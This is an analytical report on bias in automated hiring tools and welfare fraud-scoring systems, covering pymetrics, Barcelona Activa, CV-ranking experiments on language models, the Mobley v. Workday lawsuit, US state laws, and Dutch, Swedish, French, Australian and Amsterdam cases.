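Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and used them for every application in that period, so one bad session could hurt someone's applications to several employers. It also used 42 of its models for more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model got the same score twice, probably without knowing it.

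Separate employers would also reject some of the same people, because some applicants are weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues tried to account for this by examining the applications from Kline and colleagues' experiment. Rejection by every employer was no more common there than independent decisions would produce, so the excess seemed specific to employers that share a vendor. However, the experimenters had written the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to reject. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about real applicants, and nobody knows how much of the excess is due to sharing a vendor.

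The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants on 495 models. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models, though a recommendation only brings an applicant to a recruiter's attention. When the simulation limited people to jobs that similar applicants had sought, they needed 25 applications for a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

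### Barcelona's public employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, finds candidates for local employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service using about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to a staff member, who turns it into search terms. A commercial program called TalentClue searches the profiles and returns a list, and the staff member picks a shortlist from it. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

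Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. The shortlists look less equal when broken down by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
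| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women's profiles also tended to be matched with worse-paid vacancies than men's in the same sector. The pay gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12. The shortlisting gap was widest in the 46 to 55 age group, where 10.4 per cent of women and 13.3 per cent of men were shortlisted.

The shortlisting rate for people recorded as non-binary or "other" was 3.5 per cent, less than a third of the men's rate. That is about ten shortlistings from only 285 records, and the agency forwarded none of these candidates to an employer. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although that age group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, staff may have filtered them out, or someone may have cut them from the file.

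Galdón-Clavell presents the near parity in hiring as a warning against relying on totals. That is fair, but the hiring figures were never very solid, because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends out a shortlist. A total for shortlisting would have shown a disparity. In 2017 about 18 per cent of candidates were shortlisted, and the men's rate was 6.5 percentage points above the women's, which implies a ratio of women's to men's rates of roughly 0.7. By 2022 the overall rate had halved and the gap had fallen to 1.3 points, a ratio of nearly 0.9. According to the audit, the gap may have narrowed only because shortlisting became rarer for everyone, but that alone would have left the ratio unchanged.

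It is unclear how much AI contributed to these gaps. TalentClue's vendor did not reveal how the program ranks people, or whether it does more than match words. The program lets staff filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. The records also lack qualifications, skills and experience, any of which might explain part of the gaps. According to the audit, 24 per cent of records lack gender, yet it also counts more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which would leave hardly any without a gender. The audit is good evidence that a mixture of people and software produced unequal shortlists, but it offers only weak evidence about which was responsible.

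### Experiments with matched CVs

Researchers can isolate the effect of hiring software by giving it CVs that differ only in a name, an age or some other clue to the applicant's identity. Economists have long used this method to test human recruiters. In the best-known study, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that CVs with distinctively White names drew substantially more calls from employers than the same CVs with distinctively Black names.

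In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested whether the name on a CV affects how language models rank it. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers. The closer a CV's list is to that of the job advertisement, the higher the CV ranks. Adding a name changes the list slightly, and the direction of the change depends on the texts in the model's training data that contain similar names. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1 per cent of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1 per cent.

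Later experiments with chatbots found bias against different groups. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but marked Black men down. At a given cut-off, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. In the simulated recruitment exercise by Bano and Zowghi described earlier, GPT-4 and Copilot favoured men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) also examined age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. ChatGPT made people with women's names younger and less experienced when it wrote their CVs, and gave older men higher ratings when it evaluated CVs.

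Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models which seemed unbiased in simple tests favoured Black over White candidates and women over men once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. A model that passes a bias test with one prompt may therefore fail it with the prompt an employer actually uses.

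Staffing companies have begun to run such tests themselves. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work for ManpowerGroup in India, had language models write CVs for 100 invented candidates and then add clues to sex, age, home, language or disability. An embedding model ranked the CVs for five jobs. For every clue, the changes in score and the share of candidates who kept their place near the top stayed within the team's tolerance. Two other measures gave borderline results, one of them for CVs with no added clue, which suggests that the measure reflects noise. The results are reassuring, but the study was small and the company has an interest in the outcome.

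Developers have since replaced most of the models in the 2024 and 2025 experiments, so these results are a poor guide to which groups today's models favour. Matched CVs also have a more lasting limitation, because they show only whether a model reacts to the name or age itself. Real CVs from different groups also differ in career breaks, job titles, hobbies and schools, and a model that penalises career breaks will reject more mothers even if it ignores names. Matched CVs hold these details fixed, so they cannot detect this effect. Records such as those from pymetrics can reveal it, but they cannot show whether the groups were equally suited to the job.

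These tests also do not measure how many employers let a chatbot rank applicants, or what recruiters do with the ranking. Wilson and colleagues studied the recruiter's role in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they also favoured it up to 90 per cent of the time. However, they were not filling a real job and would not have to work with the person they chose.

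### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications, in a US court. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017, that every employer turned him down, and that Workday's AI tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability.

Workday was not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. In July 2024 the court let the case go ahead. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could plausibly be the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The ruling matters to every vendor because an agent can be liable in its own right.

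On 16 May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and had not received a recommendation. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that they all share the question of whether the software disadvantages older people, even if employers gave its output different weight. She did not find that the software discriminates. At this stage a court asks little more than whether the allegations are plausible, and the only consequence of certification is that others receive notice of the case.

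The evidence in the order is thin. Four other plaintiffs over 40 reported hundreds of applications and almost no interviews, and each described at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they met. But an employer's system can send an automatic email after a person has made the decision.

Workday told the court that its software does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the company advertised AI-driven job recommendations on its website and one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, grades an applicant's fit as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's tools connect to pymetrics tests trained only on current employees. Workday replied that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The pymetrics study gives the plaintiffs little support on this point because it reported on race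 and gender, not age.

The plaintiffs have since had mixed results. In June 2026 the judge kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. But Law360 also reported that she let the company withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. The plaintiffs were seeking class-action status in September, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

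Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The other asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also argues that the three tools at issue came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The law firm Seyfarth had already complained in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that one of the court's opinions mostly discusses an "AI recommendation system" without defining it.

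Of the employers the plaintiffs applied to, 112 had switched on one of the tools and nearly 500 had not. Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. Equal rejection rates for older applicants in the two groups would count heavily against the claim, but most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers, so a useful comparison would need rates by age, with and without the tools. Workday says the data handed over in the case do not include age, that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. More than three years into the case, the court has made no finding on whether any of the tools puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

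The hearing on both filings is due on 9 March 2027. If the judge breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few are likely to think one lost job application is worth the cost. There is also a dispute over whether the age law allows this type of claim. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that its disparate-impact rule protects employees but not outside applicants. Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) reported in April that the two sides were arguing over whether a higher court should review the claim early.

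In another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs do not need to prove discrimination. They allege that the vendor Eightfold compiles profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the claim rests on consumer-reporting law, which Congress wrote with credit files in mind and which lets people see and dispute what a report contains. If the claim succeeds, applicants could obtain the sort of information that the Workday plaintiffs lack.

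### Federal retreat and state laws

The EEOC initially backed Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. The agency later deleted that guidance (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, described earlier, went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and the money themselves, whereas the EEOC can investigate an employer before anyone sues.

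Several states have instead tightened their rules. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois law HB 3773 has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whatever the intent. It also bars them from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

Colorado's position is less settled. SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Mills attributes the duty of reasonable care to the Colorado law without distinguishing between the two acts, so employers can't tell from that account whether the replacement kept it.

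Connecticut's SB 5, signed on 27 May 2026, has since 1 October barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used automated technology. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but does not have to. From October 2027, employers must also tell people about the tools they use, including the kinds of data involved.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. The law requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it would not detect the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. The law does not require a tool to pass the audit. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts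 as a separate violation.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for published audits and found them at only 5 per cent. Nearly all of these audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is unsurprising, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and an employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that it doesn't. The city's guidance also lets a vendor pool data from many employers, which can hide a job with a failing ratio, as jobs X and Y illustrate, and pymetrics would have passed under that method.

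The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been ineffective. Complaints went to the wrong place, and officials checked published audits only superficially. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The city's consumer and worker protection department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

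### The dispute over disparate-impact liability

The main argument for liability without intent is that a program has no motives to prove. An employer can buy a model that rejects far more Black applicants than White ones without anybody intending or knowing it. If only intent counted, most of the faults described so far would be lawful, however harmful. Employers still have a defence if their test measures what the job requires. In *Griggs*, the case that established the doctrine, Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for jobs that people without them were already doing well.

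Opponents reply that an unequal result may not be the employer's fault. If one group has had worse schooling, it will score lower on an accurate arithmetic test. An employer who fears a lawsuit may then adjust the results by race, which is also illegal. New Haven faced this dilemma. The city threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that it had thereby discriminated against those who passed. Large employers have the further problem that, with enough jobs, some will fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Correcting for this reduced the share of pymetrics positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6 to 10.6 per cent.

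Liability might also drive employers back to interviews and hunches, which nobody can audit. Some evidence suggests that this would not help minority applicants. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a retail chain that introduced a computerised test in about 1,400 shops. Minority applicants scored lower on average, yet their share of new hires did not fall, and the people hired stayed about 10 per cent longer. Managers had apparently already been selecting for much the same qualities. The study covered only one employer, with low-paid jobs and a simple test, but it shows that introducing a test with a low impact ratio does not necessarily reduce minority hiring.

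These objections are weaker against software vendors than against a small firm with a home-made exam. A vendor can train several models for the same job and check whether one selects equally good staff with a smaller gap between groups, which would be impractical with human interviewers. It is also well placed to check whether high scorers become better workers, and a vendor or employer that can show this has a strong answer to a discrimination claim. The pymetrics training method does not show this by itself, because it compares chosen staff with strangers rather than comparing good performers with bad ones in the same job.

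## Welfare agencies that scored people for fraud

Several European governments have used models to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. When a model wrongly flags someone, the investigation may delay or stop money that their family needs for rent and food.

### What a fraud-risk model learns from

A fraud-scoring model is trained on past investigations, each labelled by whether the investigators found something wrong. The model gives each current claimant a score, usually between 0 and 1, and investigators look into the people with the highest scores. The investigators may ask for bank statements, visit the home or withhold payments during the investigation.

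People whom nobody investigated have no label. If the developer counts them all as honest, the model mostly learns whom officials used to suspect. If the developer leaves them out, the model learns only from people officials chose to investigate, and how officials chose them can create differences that do not exist among claimants in general. Suppose 20 per cent of both men and women on welfare break a rule. Officials investigate 100 women because of tips from neighbours and find that 50 have broken a rule. They also investigate 100 men because the men live in a particular district, and find that 20 have. A model trained on these 200 files will learn that women are two and a half times as likely as men to break the rules.

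The label is also a poor measure of fraud. Investigators can see that a claimant failed to report some income, but they often can't tell whether it was deliberate, so honest mistakes and cheating may get the same label. People who struggle with the language of the forms probably make more mistakes, and a model that predicts mistakes will then give them high fraud scores.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

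The Netherlands pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so even honest families can end up owing money. From 2011, politicians pushed the tax authority's benefits office to concentrate on fraud, and they pushed harder after a criminal gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

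According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the office to reclaim everything a family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families had to repay more because they had received more. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud checks, which gave it a reason to find fraud even where there was none.

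From April 2013 to November 2019 the office ran a "risk classification model" every month on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefit. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see what had raised the score. New applicants got no money until the check was over. Amnesty International reports that the office suspended payments to families who were already receiving benefits, while the office maintains that it kept paying them the old amount.

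One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign nationality raised the score but could not trigger a check on its own. The law required lawful residence, which the model did not use as an indicator. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found documents showing that the office used the nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had done so since 2013. The office dropped it only because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The data protection authority ruled that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. It reached the same conclusion about officials' own searches when they suspected organised fraud. In two such cases, they requested lists of all applicants of a particular nationality.

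The data authority started its inquiry after a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told it that nationality played no part in choosing whom to check. The head of the benefits office did not admit that this answer had been wrong or incomplete until April 2019, when the scandal was already public. The office shut the model down for good in July 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of the families an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

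Families lost jobs and homes, went bankrupt, fell ill and broke up. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, and the government had paid 19,000 of them at least €30,000 each. It was also compensating about 70,000 children. The evidence of harm is among the clearest in any case involving a government algorithm, but the model was only one of the causes of that harm.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a later study by the benefits agency, examined what happened to people after the model picked them, to find out how much the model had contributed to the scandal. The model had picked about 26,000 childcare applications and 67,000 rent applications, and staff had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. This high rate mainly means that the model was good at finding applications that officials would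 cut under the rules at the time. Of the more than 80,000 people it picked, the compensation body had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. Since the government had already compensated 19,000 parents by 2021, the model can have picked at most about 30 per cent of the recognised victims. The others were affected in other ways, for example through investigations of whole childcare organisations.

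The agency's staff also compared 1,200 files that the model had picked with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. In the model's cases, staff had phoned families or childcare providers somewhat more often, but they had also marked 39 per cent of the childcare cases for a manual check of every later change, against 31 per cent in the comparison group. The study can't show whether the model's cases ended worse, because the agency chose equal numbers of each outcome from both groups. The agency also did not reassess whether the decisions had been right, and the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable.

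Most likely, the rules and the officials who applied them caused most of the harm, and the model helped select who would face them. Using nationality in that selection was discriminatory even if everyone selected was then treated equally badly.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

In Rotterdam, reporters were able to test the model directly. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a system originally built by the consulting firm Accenture, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. According to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the model learned from 12,707 past investigations and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and Dutch language skills. The inputs also included caseworkers' opinions, but not race, ethnicity or place of birth. One caseworker had noted that a woman's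 clothing, make-up or hair was unsuitable for a job application, and Pulitzer Center reported that even remarks like this influenced the score.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, to assign a number, so the effect of one answer depended on the others. The total of these numbers determined the score. When Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old recipient, entered her details into a reconstruction of the system, changing the sex from male to female raised her score from a little over 0.4 to 0.51. On average, the same change added only about 0.02.

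Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent two years getting hold of the model and describes its tests in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Its reporters made copies of the training data, changed one characteristic for everybody, and ran the copies through the model. With everything else equal, women were on average 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. The differences grew when the reporters combined characteristics. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group as a single Dutch man.

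Some of this probably came from bad data. Age affected the score more than any other input, and being young raised it, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Around half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The city had investigated some of the others because of anonymous tips or sweeps of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so the tip problem described above could well have occurred here.

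Lighthouse Reports did not get the labels, so nobody outside the city could check whether the model wrongly flagged women or migrants more often than others. Higher scores for these groups could reflect a real difference in how often they broke the rules. But the model was clearly not very good, since the city's own tests found it 50 per cent better than picking people at random. If this means that it found one and a half times as many breaches, about 32 per cent of the people it flagged had broken a rule.

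Rotterdam stopped using the scores in 2021 and then switched to choosing people at random. The city's Court of Audit had warned of biased outcomes and criticised officials for never checking whether algorithms were better than the methods they replaced. The city told the reporters that it had found bias itself and had changed the inputs four times without getting rid of it. It also admitted that it had not used a test for over-represented groups that was included in its code.

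Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that the city investigated thousands of high-scoring people and ended the benefits of hundreds. Some of those who lost benefits had presumably broken the rules and were not victims of the model. Ceelie, whom the algorithm picked in 2021, had not broken the rules, but investigators took more than five months to close her case, and she had to explain a €150 birthday present from her brother.

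Investigations without the algorithm could be just as bad. A man whom the reporters call Oran came under suspicion in a manual check of single men in 2018. The city wanted to withhold €6,000 from his benefits over a family loan, and he spent three years in court before he cleared his name and got the money back.

### Sweden and France

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine-learning system in 2013 and used it to check parents who claimed compensation for taking time off work to look after a sick child. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed in November 2024 that the system disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without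 degrees, and was bad at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

This is stronger evidence of unequal errors than reporters could get in Rotterdam, but it does not show how many parents went without money they were owed. The agency answered that the system complied with Swedish law and that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it, whether or not they were flagged. But a parent may need the money before an investigation ends.

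The Swedish data protection authority began an inquiry in June 2025. Försäkringskassan withdrew the system during the inquiry, and in November 2025 the authority closed the case because the risk had gone, without deciding whether the system had been lawful. Försäkringskassan said it had stopped using the system in order to check it against the EU's new AI rules. It had no plans to bring the system back, because employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. This seems a much better method, because employers can confirm whether a parent was at work on a given day, so there is less need to guess from income or education who might be lying.

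Much less is known about France's system. The national family benefits agency, CNAF, gives households a risk score and uses it to choose whom to inspect. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published the code of earlier versions of the scoring model, in which low income, unemployment and combining work with a disability allowance all raised the score. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have since taken the agency to court, accusing it of discriminating against poor and disabled people.

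Poor households may score higher because benefits that depend on income require frequent declarations, which give recipients more opportunities to make mistakes. A higher score therefore does not by itself show that the model is unfair. Testing whether it wrongly sends inspectors to disabled people more often than to others would require comparing its scores with inspection results for each group. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made such a comparison for a model that vets claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. In February 2024 it found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, among other characteristics.

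### Robodebt, a scheme without training data

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, harmed a very large number of people using a fixed rule rather than a model trained on data. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher, the government demanded money back unless the person could prove they had not been overpaid.

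The arithmetic works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the rule calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits. She gets a bill for A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

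When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people without a valid basis, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

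Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* treats Robodebt as a case of risk profiling and points out that its false debts fell on people who were already badly off. Unlike the Dutch and Swedish models, which picked people for an official to check, Robodebt treated a false assumption as proof of debt. It had no training data to improve, but checking a few hundred of the debts against payslips probably would have helped.

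### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these Dutch failures when it began to design a model called Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers read each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted Smart Check to send fewer people to investigators but catch more of the faulty applications. It hoped to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

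Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions the city took. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. It cut the inputs to 15, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. It also commissioned a review from the consultancy Deloitte and asked a council of benefit recipients and advocates for advice. The council told the city to stop, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

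The city went ahead, training the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
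|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures and to Dutch citizens on the last. These figures imply that staff judged 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones to need investigating. No imperfect model could have equalised all the measures with such different base rates, for the same mathematical reason as in the COMPAS dispute. The city had decided to equalise the share of each group that it wrongly flagged, so that pointless investigations would burden every group equally.

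By that standard, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent worse off than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as badly off as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent worse off than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose staff had judged 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants to be worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants counts as 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 cases, half of the group's total weight is on cases worth investigating. Weighting the 40 Western applicants judged worth investigating at 1.25 and the other 60 at 0.83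 gives that group the same share, so telling the groups apart no longer helps the model predict which cases staff judged worth investigating.

This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the old applications, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and that parents, a group the city had not thought to test for, were worse off than before.

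In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. An investigator still checked each flag, and another employee made the final decision. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than they were at picking out the applications that needed attention. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than foreigners.

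The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Its scores were therefore too high for ordinary applications, and the city could have raised the threshold of 0.56 to compensate. It is less clear why the bias reversed. The correction may have overshot because new applicants differed from old ones, but chance could also explain some of the change. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

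The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he could not justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured the caseworkers' own bias but had not corrected it.

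### Whether fair scoring is possible

Critics see Amsterdam as proof that scoring people for fraud is wrong in principle. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, said it had used every tool that responsible-AI experts recommend on something that was still "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that correcting for nationality does not protect migrant women, that correcting for migrant women does not protect those in particular postcodes, and that the combinations never end. He also objected to judging what people will do by what others did in the past. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration, even when a human makes the final decision. It argues that no model can be neutral, because fraud is so hard to observe that agencies have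 to use proxies such as honest mistakes, and because the records reflect past discrimination.

Others draw nearly the opposite lesson. The city looked for bias, found it, and stopped after 1,600 applications, whereas the Dutch benefits office ran its model for more than six years. Testing also revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had been looking for. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that caseworkers have the same layered biases de Zwart complained of.

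The mathematical trade-offs are a weak argument for a ban, since they apply to caseworkers as much as to models. Amnesty International's point about labels is much stronger. If investigators judge one group more severely, a model can pass every test against their judgements and still be unfair, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The argument against a ban, that testing works, holds only if the agency wants to know whether its model is unfair. Rotterdam did not use the bias test it had, CNAF never did an audit, and even Amsterdam missed the effect on parents until outsiders looked.

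Random checks, which Rotterdam adopted, avoid the problem of deciding whom to suspect, but they disturb more innocent people for each breach they find. At Rotterdam's rate of 21 per cent, finding 100 breaches takes about 476 random investigations, 376 of them of innocent people. A model that is 50 per cent better than random selection would need about 317 investigations, 217 of them of innocent people. Whether it is worth investigating another 159 innocent people so that everyone runs the same risk is a political question, and the answer depends heavily on how unpleasant the investigations are. Random checks also produce labels that do not depend on anyone's suspicions, so an agency needs some of them anyway if it wants to build or test a model.

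De Zwart has suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not claimed it. Such a model would probably have skewed data too, but the people it wrongly picked would get an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

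## Slanted text in the training of language models

A language model learns mostly from text that strangers wrote for other purposes, unlike a welfare agency's fraud model, which learns from the agency's own files.

### How a model takes on a viewpoint

Suppose that 500 web pages in a country's language call a government reform a success and another 500 call it a failure. A model trained on them will be about equally likely to produce either verdict. If censors delete 400 of the critical pages, 83 per cent of the remaining pages are favourable. If newspapers and websites then carry 1,500 copies of an official article praising the reform, the favourable share rises to 95 per cent. Unless the developer removes the copies, training gives them as much weight as the separate opinions of 1,500 people.

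Foreign coverage of the reform may be far more critical, but it influences answers in the local language less, because a model relies most on text in the language of the question.

Commercial pressures add to the imbalance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, points out that prominent Western news sites charge readers and most of them block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. State media are usually free because they do not need subscription income.

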